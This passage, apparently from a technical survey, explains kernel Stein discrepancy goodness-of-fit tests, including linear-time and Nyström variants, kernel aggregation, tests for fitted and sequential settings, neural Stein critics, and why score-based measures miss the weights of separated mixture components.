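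With the inverse multiquadric kernel, the KSD can stay above zero even when the samples converge weakly to the model. For example, if n − 1 points of a sample are drawn from a standard normal model and one point is placed at distance n from the centre, the sample converges weakly to the model as n grows, because the stray point holds only 1/n of the weight. But that point's pair with itself contributes about n²/n² = 1 to KSD², so KSD² does not go to zero. One corrupted data point can dominate the result in the same way. Barp and colleagues construct bounded Stein kernels for which the KSD goes to zero exactly when the samples converge weakly. These kernels vary with location, so the user has to choose a sensible centre.

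None of these theorems establishes how small the KSD must be to ensure a small error. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) warns that the control may be loose in unfavourable settings, so the error can be large even when the KSD is close to zero. Weak convergence also doesn't guarantee that averages of unbounded functions, such as means and variances, converge. Liu and colleagues' monograph on Stein's method cites 2025 work by Kanagawa and colleagues that gives conditions under which a small KSD controls those averages as well.

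## Making Stein tests cheaper, stronger and valid for fitted models

Given enough independent data, the basic KSD test detects any fixed wrong model. However, its running time grows with the square of the sample size, and its power depends on the analyst's choice of kernel. Its level is correct only if the analyst fixes the model before seeing the test data and fixes the sample size before seeing any result.

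### Using fewer pairs

The simplest way to save time is to use each data point once, pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. With 1,000 points this leaves 500 pairs instead of 499,500. Liu, Lee and Jordan proposed this version too, and found that it performs much worse than the full test.

The reason is noise. In the previous section's example, with the model N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the standard deviation under a correct model is about 1.49/n for the full estimate and 1.49/√n for the version with separate pairs. With 1,000 points, these are 0.0015 and 0.047. If the data's true mean is 0.3, both estimates average 0.052, which is 35 of these standard deviations above zero for the full estimate but only 1.1 for the version with separate pairs.

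An analyst can also use more than n/2 pairs but fewer than all of them. In *Efficient Aggregated Kernel Tests using Incomplete U-statistics*, Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2022) built such tests, with running times that can be set anywhere between linear and quadratic. Their linear-time tests matched or beat earlier linear-time tests.

### A few test locations

Jitkrittum, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test*, kept all the data but evaluated the worst critic at only a few locations. Before rescaling, that critic is the previous section's function b, whose value b(v) at a location v is an average over the data. The KSD measures the size of the whole function b, which requires all pairs of data points, but computing b(v) takes only one pass through the data. The square of the finite-set Stein discrepancy (FSSD) is the average of b(v)² over J locations and,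 in d dimensions, over the d components of b.

A Gaussian kernel makes b so smooth that it can't be zero over a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. For a wrong model, if the analyst draws the locations at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that b is zero at any of them is therefore zero. Even one location is then enough to detect the wrong model in the limit of infinite data.

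With limited data, the location v matters a lot. For data from N(0, 1) and a kernel of width 1, b(v) is 0.55·exp(−v²/4) for the earlier model A, N(0.78, 1), and 0.27·v·exp(−v²/4) for model B, N(0, 4). A's shifted mean is easiest to detect at v = 0, where B's error cannot be detected. B's excess width is easiest to detect at v = ±1.41.

Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore optimise the locations and the kernel width. For large n, the test's power depends mainly on the ratio FSSD²/σ, where σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimated FSSD² when the model is wrong. They used 20% of the data to maximise this ratio by gradient ascent and ran the test on the other 80%. If they had used the same data for both, they would have favoured locations where the sample happened to look odd, and the test would have rejected too many correct models. Their threshold doesn't need an n by n table either, because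 under a correct model the statistic has the same kind of limiting distribution as the KSD estimate but with only dJ weights, which the analyst can estimate from the data.

Jitkrittum and colleagues compared six tests, with J = 5 and 200 trials per setting. In one experiment the model was a standard normal, and the 1,000 data points came from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The power of the full KSD test dropped quickly as the dimension grew, while the optimised FSSD test did well. The FSSD test did poorly with random locations, so the gain came from the optimisation. They explain that the KSD measures b over the whole space, including the large parts where model and data hardly differ.

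The other model was a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 40 hidden units. When noise corrupted all the weights, the optimised FSSD test matched the full KSD test at every noise level. When it corrupted one of the 2,000 weights, the two tests performed similarly on smaller samples. The KSD test did somewhat better on larger ones but needed roughly ten times the computation. Two-sample tests using samples from the model did not detect this error even with large samples.

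The optimised locations also show where a model fails. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted mixtures of Gaussians to the coordinates of 5,500 robberies in Chicago in 2016 and tested them on another 5,500 held out from the fitting. A mixture of two Gaussians fitted worst in the right-hand tail of the data. A mixture of ten removed part of that misfit, and what remained was on the left. The test rejected both mixtures. The data have a sharp edge that follows the city's geography, which is hard to reproduce with any sum of Gaussians.

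### Random features and landmarks

A Gaussian kernel can also be written as an average of waves, which gives a different way to reduce computation. In one dimension, KSD² is the average of the squared Stein violations of the critics cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) over frequencies ω drawn from a bell curve. Averaging over only M randomly drawn frequencies estimates KSD² in time proportional to nM.

These waves, called random Fourier features, can fail to detect a wrong model because its violation can be exactly zero over a whole band of frequencies. If every sampled frequency falls inside that band, no amount of data will reveal the error. The values b(v) above avoid this because the kernel smooths them. *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests* (Kalinke, Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2026) credits Huggins and Mackey with pointing out this flaw. In 2018 they developed a broader family of random-feature Stein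 discrepancies. Other members of that family can work well, but they are different statistics from the KSD and need well-chosen settings.

Kalinke and colleagues keep the KSD but approximate it using m of the n data points as landmarks. The KSD is the size of a function that averages n functions, one per data point. The Nyström method replaces this average with the closest function that can be built from only the m landmark functions. This requires computing an m by n table and an m by m table, then solving a linear system in time that grows with m³. For 50,000 data points and 224 landmarks, filling the m by n table and solving the system each take roughly 11 million steps, whereas the full n by n table has 2.5 billion entries. The same landmarks also speed up every bootstrap round.

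Kalinke and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the tails of the Stein kernel, the fast test still reaches the correct level as n grows, and the smallest errors it can detect shrink at the same rate as for the full test. Dropping most of the functions could have reduced power, since the approximation can only shrink the estimate, but in their experiments on directions and on whole curves, the fast test matched the full test's power in much less time. For anyone who already trusts the KSD with a particular kernel, the fast test is the most direct replacement for the full one.

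### Choosing the kernel

Most of the tests above use a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between data points. This "median heuristic" adapts to the scale of the data but not to how the model is wrong. A narrow kernel is needed to detect fine errors, and a wide one is better for broad shifts. Choosing the width on a separate part of the data, as the FSSD test does, leaves less data for the test itself.

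*KSD Aggregated Goodness-of-fit Test* (Schrab, Guedj and Gretton, 2022) introduces KSDAgg, which runs the test with many kernels on all the data and rejects the model if any of the tests does. If ten tests were each run at the 0.05 level, together they would reject a correct model too often. Running each at 0.005 would prevent this but be stricter than necessary, because tests on the same data tend to reject together. KSDAgg uses the bootstrap to find the highest individual levels that keep the combined level at 0.05.

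Schrab and colleagues show theoretically that KSDAgg, without knowing which kernel in its collection is best, can detect errors nearly as small as that kernel could, with only a logarithmic loss. On synthetic and real data, it had higher power than other quadratic-time KSD tests that adapt their kernel. But it can't compensate if every kernel in the collection is poor.

### Spectral regularisation and minimax rates

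Even a well-chosen kernel gives some kinds of error very little weight. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, write the KSD as

KSD² = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ²

Here the relative error p(x)/q(x) − 1 is a sum of patterns, ordered roughly from coarse to fine, and uᵢ is the amount of pattern i. The weights λᵢ depend on the model and the kernel and shrink towards zero. If a coarse pattern has weight 1 and a fine one has weight 0.01, a fine error adds one hundredth as much to KSD² as an equally large coarse error, and random variation in the coarse patterns can easily hide it.

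Spectral regularisation evens out the weights, for example by replacing λᵢ with λᵢ/(λᵢ + c). With c = 0.01, the two weights become 0.99 and 0.5. A very small c would make them nearly equal, but the statistic would then pick up more noise from fine patterns that the sample is too small to measure. The patterns and weights normally depend on averages over the model, so computing them would again require model samples. Hagrass and colleagues avoid this by estimating them from the data.

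They judge tests by their minimax rates. They measure distance from the model by the χ²-divergence, which is the average over q of (p/q − 1)², and consider every data distribution in some class that is at least a distance Δ from the model. If Δ is too small, every test with the correct level will miss at least one of these distributions. The minimax rate is how fast the smallest detectable Δ shrinks as the sample grows, for the best possible test and the distribution that is hardest to detect.

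The rates depend on β and θ. The weights λᵢ shrink like i^(−β), and a larger θ means the relative error is smoother, so more of it lies in the coarse patterns.

| | Smallest detectable Δ | With β = 2 and θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible test, matched by the regularised test over a wide range of θ | n^(−4θβ/(4θβ + 1)) | n^(−0.8) |
| Plain KSD test | no better than n^(−2θ/(2θ + 1)) | n^(−0.5) |

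In the last column, detecting errors 100 times smaller takes about 320 times as much data for the regularised test and at least 10,000 times as much for the plain one. The best c depends on β and θ, which are unknown in practice. Hagrass and colleagues therefore combine tests with several values of c, much as KSDAgg combines kernels, and lose only a slowly growing factor.

A minimax rate describes the worst case and ignores constants, so the regularised test may not beat the plain one against a particular wrong model. If the model's error is a simple shift, the plain test's emphasis on coarse patterns is an advantage. But in Hagrass and colleagues' experiments on ordinary vectors, points on a sphere and curves, the regularised tests had higher power.

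### Testing a model on the data that fitted it

All these tests assume a fixed model. Analysts often have a family of models instead, such as all normal distributions, and fit its parameters to the same data they use for the test. They are then testing a composite hypothesis, which is that the data came from some member of the family.

Fitting pulls the model towards the sample, so the fitted model matches the sample better than the true one would. Suppose the family is N(θ, 1), with θ set to the sample mean, and the critic is the constant f = 1. The Stein violation is the average of θ − x over the data, which is zero for every dataset. The ordinary bootstrap treats θ as known in advance. It gives the terms θ − x random signs and sets its threshold from the spread of the resulting averages around zero, so a test with this critic alone would never reject. The KSD uses many critics and fitting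 affects only some of them, so the distortion is less extreme, but the threshold can still be much too high.

In 2025 Key and colleagues proposed composite tests based on the MMD and the KSD. Their most reliable calibration is the parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each and recomputes the statistic. This reproduces the effect of fitting, but it requires good samples from the model, which are rarely available for an energy-based model. Key and colleagues proved that the parametric bootstrap works for the MMD, but tested it only experimentally for the KSD. They also tried the faster random-sign bootstrap for the KSD, again without a proof.

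In *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, Brück, Reimoser and Baier (2025) proved that fitting the parameters adds a random term to the KSD statistic's limiting distribution. The random-sign bootstrap omits this term, so it is invalid even with unlimited data. Their alternative, which needs no samples from the model, resamples the observed data with replacement, refits the parameters to each new dataset, and adds a correction based on how the Stein kernel changes with the parameters.

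Brück and colleagues tested whether data came from any normal distribution, with mean and covariance unknown. When the data were normal, both KSD tests kept their level in one dimension, but in four dimensions only the new one did so reasonably well. To measure power, they drew 100 to 500 points from two equal normal clusters centred at +μ and −μ on the first axis, with μ = 1 or 2, in one, two and four dimensions. Both KSD tests had clearly higher power than the MMD tests in every setting, and the new KSD test had higher power than Key and colleagues' version. Brück and colleagues attribute the KSD's advantage to its use of the model's density, since the MMD tests use only samples from the model.

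This is good evidence for one kind of error in low dimensions. But the main plots don't show level and power for the same test, because the kernel is five times as wide in the power plots as in the level plots. Brück and colleagues also had to avoid the median heuristic, since a width computed from the data could change the limiting distribution.

Refitting the model hundreds of times is slow. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*, by Huang and Niu, presents a method that needs only one fit. It uses the influence function, which measures how much each data point moved the fitted parameters. Before attaching the random signs, the method adds the resulting change in the Stein violation to each point's own contribution. In the example above, a point x contributes θ − x, and its effect on the sample mean changes the violation by x − θ. These cancel,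 so the bootstrap values are zero, like the statistic.

In a test of normality with 100 points, the unadjusted bootstrap rejected about 1% of truly normal datasets instead of the intended 5%, while the adjusted one rejected between 4.7% and 7%. On one set of data from two clusters, the adjusted test had a power of 0.52 and the unadjusted test 0.09.

Huang and Niu also ran their test and the one by Brück and colleagues on harder families. The rates below are for data drawn from the family, so they should all be 0.05.

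| Family | Data points | Influence-adjusted | Brück and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel exponential family, 1 dimension | 100 | 0.052 | 0.074 |
| Kernel exponential family, 2 dimensions | 100 | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Kernel exponential family, 3 dimensions | 100 | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Interactions in a ring of 8 variables | 100 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine, 30 visible units | 300 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

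The influence-adjusted test was typically 11 to 65 times as fast. For the Boltzmann machine, it took 0.03 seconds per dataset, against 1.24 for the other test. Both tests rejected correct Boltzmann machines far less often than they should have, which shows that guarantees for large samples may not hold at 300 points. Brück and colleagues' test was also better at detecting heavy-tailed noise in that model, with a power of 0.91 against 0.78.

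The choice of calibration can change the conclusion. Huang and Niu tested models of how ten proteins interact in 240 lung tumours. For models that allowed 18 specified interactions or fewer, their test gave p-values of 0.001, while Brück and colleagues' gave 0.11 to 0.24. Huang and Niu consider their own result more plausible biologically, but nobody knows the true model. Neither test rejected the models that allowed all 45 possible interactions, after correction for testing several models. These models have 145 and 190 parameters for 240 tumours, so the tests may have lacked power.

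None of this theory covers a neural network with millions of weights, because it assumes a small, fixed number of parameters that the data determine. For a neural energy, the practical solution is to test on held-out data. The fitted model does not depend on those data, so the ordinary bootstrap is valid for large samples. But this tests the fitted model rather than the family, so with enough held-out data the test will reject even a model from the right family, because its estimated parameters are slightly wrong.

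### Stopping early

Suppose an analyst tests a model on 100 points, gets a p-value of 0.07, collects 100 more and tests again. Each extra test is another chance to reject a correct model. For an ordinary test of a mean, five tests at the 0.05 level, evenly spaced as the data accumulate, raise the chance of a false rejection to about 14%.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, avoid this problem by turning the test into a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the model on each new data point. After point x_t, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + a_t·g_t(x_t), where a_t is the share of the wealth at stake, between 0 and 1, and

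g_t(x) = Σᵢ h_q(xᵢ, x) / Σᵢ M(xᵢ), with both sums over the earlier points

If the model is correct, h_q(xᵢ, x) averages to zero over x, so the bet is fair. For every x, h_q(xᵢ, x) is at least −M(xᵢ), so the gambler can't lose more than the stake. For the model N(0, 1) and the inverse multiquadric kernel, M(y) = |y|(1 + |y|) + 3 works. If the first two points are 1 and 2, then h_q(1, 2) = 0.88 and M(1) = 5, so the payoff is 0.88/5 ≈ 0.18. If the gambler stakes half their wealth, it grows by 9%.

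The test rejects the model as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the wealth in a fair game starts at 1 and never goes negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The analyst can therefore check after every observation and stop or continue for any reason, and the chance of rejecting a correct model stays at or below 5%. This guarantee holds exactly at every sample size, whereas the bootstrap tests are only approximately valid for finite samples.

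If the model is wrong, the wealth eventually grows exponentially under mild conditions. For instance, if the logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.02 per observation, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 observations. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas tested the model N(0, 1) on data with means between 0.40 and 0.50. The standard KSD test rejected less than half the time with 20 observations and always with 400, but an analyst would have had to choose the sample size without knowing how wrong the model was. The sequential test had high power after 150 observations and eventually rejected in every case.

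The bound M is the method's main limitation. Someone has to derive it for each model, and a loose bound makes the payoffs small and the test slow. With the inverse multiquadric kernel, the derivation works if the score grows no faster than linearly, as it does for normal distributions and the restricted Boltzmann machine with continuous visible units. The total computation still grows with the square of the number of observations.

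The method can also test a family of models. The analyst keeps a separate wealth for each parameter value and rejects the family only when the smallest reaches 20. This is valid without any correction for fitting, but finding the smallest wealth can be a hard optimisation problem. The guarantee fails for MCMC output because successive points depend on each other. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas suggest discarding the early part of the chain and using only widely spaced points, which reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it.

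## Training a neural network to find the misfit

The kernel tests above take their critics from a function space that the analyst chooses in advance, and a badly chosen kernel can have almost no power in high dimensions. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues replaced the kernel with a neural network in *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020). The network takes a data point x and returns a vector f(x) with as many components as x. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the Stein violation. The learned Stein discrepancy is the violation that the trained network reaches on fresh data.

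### The best possible critic

Without a limit on its size, a network could increase the violation forever by scaling up its output. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty on the critic's squared length and maximise

average over p of [f · s_q + ∇ · f] − λ · (average over p of ‖f‖²)

where the analyst sets λ > 0. By Stein's identity for p, the first average equals the average of f · δ, where δ = s_q − s_p is the error in the model's score. Completing the square gives

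objective = (1/4λ) · [F(p‖q) − average over p of ‖2λf − δ‖²]

Only the last term depends on the critic, and it is zero when

f = δ/(2λ) = (∇ log q − ∇ log p)/(2λ)

So the best critic is the score error multiplied by a constant, as Hu and colleagues proved in 2018. Without the penalty, its violation is the average of δ · δ/(2λ), which is the Fisher divergence divided by 2λ. When λ = 0.5, the violation equals the Fisher divergence. The best critic for the earlier model A, N(0.78, 1), with data from N(0, 1), is then the constant 0.78.

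The completed square is also useful when the critic is imperfect. Repasky, Cheng and Xie (2022) use it to monitor training in *Neural Stein critics with staged $L^2$-regularization* (their penalty is λ/2, so their best critic is δ/λ). The objective can be computed on held-out data without knowing s_p, and it measures how far a critic is from the best one, up to a constant that is the same for all critics of a given model. Multiplied by 4λ, it also gives a lower bound on the Fisher divergence for any critic, apart from sampling error. The learned Stein discrepancy doesn't give this bound because it leaves out the penalty, so doubling the critic doubles the reported value.

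### Fitting the critic and running the test

Grathwohl and colleagues compute the divergence ∇ · f with Hutchinson's estimator, described earlier for diffusion models. The computation grows linearly with the number of data points.

To compare models, the evaluator splits the data into training, validation and test parts and trains a separate critic for each model. The model with the lowest violation on the test part ranks best. The evaluator uses the validation part to detect overfitting. In one demonstration, the data came from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, the model had the wrong mean, and the critic had only 100 training points. The violation on those points soon exceeded the theoretical maximum. The average on the validation data can also mislead, because an overfitted critic's values vary greatly from point to point. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore keep the critic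 whose validation mean minus standard deviation is highest.

For a goodness-of-fit test, they train the critic to maximise the mean violation divided by its standard deviation, because that ratio determines the power. On n test points they compute

t = √n · m/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of f · s_q + ∇ · f over those points. The test rejects the model at the 0.05 level if t exceeds 1.645. (One passage in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the algorithm has it right.) With model A and its best critic, 100 test points give a t of about 7.8.

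This threshold is much easier to obtain than the kernel tests' thresholds. The critic is trained without the test points, so under a correct model the n values are independent with mean zero, and t is approximately standard normal. The analyst needs no bootstrap, no n by n table and no samples from the model. For each of three sizes of Boltzmann machine, Grathwohl and colleagues ran 200 tests on correct models and checked whether the values of t were normally distributed. The p-values were 0.29, 0.68 and 0.45, which gave no evidence against normality.

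### Results on Boltzmann machines

The main experiments used restricted Boltzmann machines with continuous visible units, in three sizes: 50 visible and 40 hidden units, 100 and 80, and 200 and 100. In each trial, Grathwohl and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a machine with random parameters, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.06 to its weights. Each test assessed whether the points came from the altered machine. The neural test used 800 points for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The kernel tests with adjustable settings used 200 points to tune those settings and 800 for testing.

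With 50 visible units, the neural test performed about as well as the linear-time kernel tests (the KSD with separate pairs and the finite-set test). It outperformed them as the dimension grew, and in high dimensions it matched the full quadratic-time KSD test. A two-sample MMD test on MCMC samples was competitive at 50 dimensions but did worse than all the Stein tests at higher dimensions. Against the strongest competitor, the test results are closer to a tie than the abstract's phrase "outperforms existing methods" suggests, though the neural test needs less computation.

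A second experiment measured the size of the misfit rather than testing whether there was one. Since the score of a Boltzmann machine has a formula, Grathwohl and colleagues could compute the Fisher divergence between the original and altered machines and check the trained critics against it. The learned discrepancy was close to the theoretical value even in 200 dimensions. It also separated small alterations more clearly than either KSD estimate, which had wider error bars. This is good evidence that a network with two hidden layers can learn a score error in 200 dimensions from 800 points, at least when the error is as smooth as this one.

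### The Glow experiment and its puzzle

Real images are harder, and their true score is unknown. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a small version of Glow, a normalising flow with an exact likelihood, on the MNIST handwritten digits and saved it ten times during training. Its negative log-likelihood was between 2.0 and 1.8 bits per dimension. They split the 10,000 test images into 8,000 for training critics, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final values.

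The learned discrepancy and the negative log-likelihood both fell during training. The score-matching objective (the average Hyvärinen score) did not correlate strongly with likelihood. The published plots have no vertical scale, so they show only trends. The experiment also doesn't show that the method can rank models with similar likelihoods, because a fall of even 0.2 bits per dimension is more than 100 nats per image.

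With ideal critics, the two measures would put the checkpoints in the same order. The learned discrepancy would be F/(2λ), the average Hyvärinen score is F − J(p), and neither λ nor J(p) changes from one checkpoint to the next. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the measures disagreed, so either the estimates differ from these ideal values or the formulas don't apply to the data. They didn't test the cause, so the two explanations below are inferences.

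One possible reason the trained critic gives less noisy results than the Hyvärinen score is that it is too smooth to pick up fine irregularities in the model. The *ideal* critic, however, contains the model's score, so its divergence contains the same second derivatives that make the Hyvärinen score noisy. For the earlier model that is perfect except for a ripple of 0.001 · sin(100x) in its log-density, the ideal critic with λ = 0.5 is 0.1 · cos(100x). The violation averages 0.005 but swings by about 10 in either direction from point to point, so an evaluator would need about two million test points to bring the standard error down to 0.005. A modest network trained on a few thousand images would probably miss the ripple and learn the broad errors, which matter more for likelihood. Choosing critics by validation mean minus standard deviation also reduces noise, because it rules out critics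 with highly variable values.

If this explanation is right, the learned discrepancy followed likelihood partly because the critics were not ideal. With a larger critic and far more data, the discrepancy would approach the Fisher divergence and could rank models differently from likelihood, as the Fisher divergence does for the earlier models A and B.

The other explanation is that whole-number pixel values violate the smoothness conditions of score matching, as Song and Kingma note. The usual preparation for a flow adds uniform noise to each value, but this leaves abrupt steps in the density. Integration by parts then produces an extra term at every step, like the one at the edge of the waiting times in an earlier section. For data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average Hyvärinen score of a one-dimensional model is

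∫₀¹ s_q(x)² dx + 2[s_q(1) − s_q(0)]

Making a model's log-density fall very steeply within a tiny distance of each end can push this towards minus infinity while hardly changing the model's likelihood. An unlimited critic could use the same edges, so the ideal learned discrepancy would be infinite for every smooth model. In practice, the trained network's limited steepness keeps the value finite.

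Smoothing the test images slightly and recomputing both measures would help distinguish the explanations, as would repeating the experiment with larger critics. Grathwohl and colleagues did neither, but one of their training experiments somewhat supports the first explanation. They fitted models that unmix signals with Laplace-distributed sources, so the data contained no pixels. Score matching did about as well as maximum likelihood in 10 and 30 dimensions but broke down numerically in 40 and 50, a failure they attribute to the second derivatives it requires. Training against a neural critic, which needs only first derivatives of the model's log-density, gave a test log-likelihood of −25.36 in 50 dimensions, compared with −25.53 for maximum likelihood.

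### Starting with a strong penalty

In theory, λ only rescales the best critic, but Repasky and colleagues found that it strongly affects training. They proposed starting with a large λ and lowering it in stages.

With a large λ, the target δ/λ is small, so the network's weights barely have to move from their starting values. Over such short distances, a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights, and training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel determined by the initial weights. Researchers call this lazy training. Suppose we split the score error δ into a part δ₁ that this kernel learns quickly and a remainder δ₂. After training for time t, the idealised kernel regression satisfies

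error of λf ≤ exp(−tλc) · ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖

where c measures how quickly the kernel learns the slowest component of δ₁. A larger λ removes the first term sooner. The second term remains until the network moves beyond the lazy regime, and lowering λ is meant to let it do so. Staying at a large λ for too long leads to overfitting. Repasky and colleagues proved that the real network stays close to the kernel regression when λ is large, with an additional error from n training points that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. They have no theorem for the later stages, where λ falls.

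Their simulations used a model with two equal, overlapping Gaussian clusters. The data had the same cluster centres but different variances and correlations in the first two coordinates. They trained each critic on 2,000 points, and the table gives the range of average power across the settings they tried.

| Dimensions | Test points | Power with fixed λ | Power with staged λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.84 |
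| 10 | 200 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.92–0.93 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.24–0.96 | 0.995–1.00 |

In 25 dimensions, the best fixed λ already reached 0.96, but an analyst with real data wouldn't know which value was best. Staging mainly helps by making a very poor choice of λ less likely.

Repasky and colleagues also compared their test with the KSD in 50 dimensions, using between 100 and 2,500 data points. The neural test, which used half of the points for training, had higher power at every sample size, even when the KSD used the kernel width that maximised its power, a quarter of the median distance between points. On a laptop, the neural test was also faster for samples of more than 1,000 points, including training time. But all the kernels in this comparison were Gaussian, and neither paper on neural tests reports a comparison with the inverse multiquadric kernel, which did far better in Gorham and Mackey's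 experiment.

Their version of the test sets its threshold by drawing fresh samples from the model, so it loses one of the method's advantages. Drawing samples works for Gaussian mixtures but rarely for energy-based models, for which the t-statistic is the better choice.

Like the optimised test locations in the previous section, a trained critic can show where the model fails. Repasky and colleagues mixed 97% Boltzmann machine samples with 3% real images of the digit 1, and tested the mixture against the same machine. Among 6,000 held-out images, those with the highest values of f · s_q + ∇ · f were real digits. Staging gave no lasting advantage here, since the best critics with a fixed λ ended up about as good.

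### Checking ten million Markov chains

Small samples are the hardest setting for a neural critic. With large samples, the critic has plenty of training data, while the KSD's table of pairs becomes too large to compute. In *Event Generation with Parallel Langevin Sampling and Learned Stein Diagnostics*, Verheyen (2026) simulates particle collisions by running 10 million Langevin chains in parallel and keeping only the last point of each, so a KSD would involve about 50 trillion pairs. He knows the distribution of collisions up to its normalising constant and uses the critic to show when the chains have reached that distribution.

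Verheyen first tried the method on a random process whose exact distribution is known after every step, so that he could calculate the ideal discrepancy. The learned value tracked it closely in both 4 and 16 dimensions. He then removed a region holding 20% of the probability from the target, as physicists do when they exclude some kinds of collision. This made the discrepancy level off above zero, however long the chains ran. He fixed this by multiplying the critic by a function that is zero at the region's boundary, as described earlier.

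For collisions that produce a Z boson and zero to three gluons, Verheyen declared the chains converged at the first check where the discrepancy was within one standard error of zero. This took 20, 50, 75 and 115 steps, respectively. Starting the chains from a neural approximation of the target that takes little compute reduced this to 5, 5, 35 and 55. A value near zero could also mean that the critic had missed something, but Verheyen ran at least 50 further steps each time, and the distributions of several physical quantities agreed with those from a standard method within statistical error.

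### Objections

Points that train the critic can't also test the model. In the Boltzmann-machine experiments, only 100 of 1,000 points entered the t-statistic, and for a given critic, t would have been about three times as large with all 1,000. Repasky and colleagues varied the split of 500 points in 50 dimensions and found that power was near one for a range of splits, so they recommend an even split. However, the difference they had to detect was large, and with a subtle one, fewer splits would work as well. Verheyen uses tenfold cross-validation, evaluating each point with a critic trained on the other nine tenths of the data. This uses all the data, but the critics share most of their training points, so the values are no longer independent and the simple normal threshold is no longer justified.

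The answer also depends on how the analyst builds and trains the network. In the 25-dimensional simulations, changing λ alone moved the power from 0.24 to 0.96. At one of the fixed values of λ, the power had a standard deviation of 0.10 across repeated training runs. By contrast, two analysts who compute a KSD with the same data and kernel get the same number. Dependence on the network is most troublesome when ranking models, because each model has its own critic. A model whose errors are hard for the network to learn will look better than one with equally large but simpler errors.

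The most serious objection is that a null result is hard to interpret. A value near zero may mean that the model fits, that the network was too small, or that the optimiser stopped in the wrong place. A rejection is trustworthy even if training went badly, because any fixed critic that satisfies Stein's identity averages zero under a correct model, so a poor critic doesn't raise the test's level. Liu and colleagues stress that the choice of critic set affects the mathematical properties of a Stein discrepancy, and here the effective set is whatever gradient descent reaches. The KSD's guarantee of detecting any fixed wrong model doesn't extend to a trained critic. Repasky and colleagues prove high power only if the network's initial kernel can represent most of the score error, and nobody can check this without knowing the score of the data.

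An evaluator can partly test the critic by deliberately damaging the model, for instance by adding noise to its weights, and checking whether the same training procedure detects the damage. If it does, the critic can find errors of that kind and size with that much data.

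## Why scores miss the weights of separated clusters

The Fisher divergence, the KSD and the neural critics all compare a model with data through the model's score at the data points. A model whose score is right wherever there are data can therefore do well on all of them, even if its probabilities are badly wrong. This happens when a distribution consists of well-separated clusters, because the score near one cluster hardly depends on how much probability the other clusters have.

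### Two distant clusters

Suppose the data come from a single bell curve, and the model is a mixture of that curve and another one far away:

q(x) = w·g₁(x) + (1 − w)·g₂(x), with g₁ = N(−6, 1) and g₂ = N(6, 1)

The data follow g₁. With w = 0.001, 99.9% of the model's samples land in a place where there are no data.

The score of any mixture is a weighted average of its clusters' scores:

∇ log q(x) = r₁(x)·∇ log g₁(x) + r₂(x)·∇ log g₂(x)

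where rₖ(x) is the probability that a model sample found at x came from cluster k. In this example the two clusters' scores differ by 12 at every x, so the error in the model's score is 12·r₂(x), with

r₂(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−12x)·w/(1 − w))

At x = −5, a typical data point, r₂ is about 10^−26 for w = 0.5 and 10^−23 for w = 0.001. The score switches from one cluster's to the other's around the point where r₂ = ½. Making w 500 times smaller, from 0.5 to 0.001, moves this point only from 0 to −0.58. Even then, only about three data points in 100 million fall beyond it.

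Near the left cluster, log q(x) is almost exactly log g₁(x) + log w. Taking the gradient removes log w, just as it removes log Z, because both are constant in x. Integrating the score along a path from one cluster to the other would recover the relative weights, but the path crosses a gap that contains no data.

In *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) computed the Fisher divergence for mixtures of this kind, using the definition with a factor of one half. Their values are consistent with clusters at −6 and +6 with variance 1. The table lists them alongside the KL divergence, which is ln(1/w) for the first three rows.

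| Data | Model's weight on the left cluster | Halved Fisher divergence | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cluster only | 0.5 | 5.5 × 10^−8 | 0.69 |
| Left cluster only | 0.1 | 1.7 × 10^−7 | 2.30 |
| Left cluster only | 0.001 | 1.6 × 10^−6 | 6.91 |
| Both clusters equally | 0.4 | 1.2 × 10^−9 | 0.02 |
| Both clusters equally | 0.1 | 3.8 × 10^−8 | 0.51 |
| Both clusters equally | 0.001 | 7.6 × 10^−7 | 2.76 |

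A model with only the left cluster, centred at −5.998 instead of −6, has a halved Fisher divergence of 2 × 10^−6. By this measure it is worse than the model that puts 99.9% of its probability in the wrong place.

The Fisher divergence does detect a cluster that the model lacks completely. If the data are split evenly and the model is g₁ alone, half the data points have a score error of 12, and the divergence is 72. But if the model gives the missing cluster a weight of even 0.001, the divergence no longer detects the fault. This case is equivalent, by symmetry, to the last row of the table.

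The extra cluster lowers the held-out log-likelihood by ln(1/w), provided that the estimate of Z includes that cluster. If annealed importance sampling misses it, the estimate is wZ instead of Z, which raises the reported log-likelihood by ln(1/w) and cancels the reduction.

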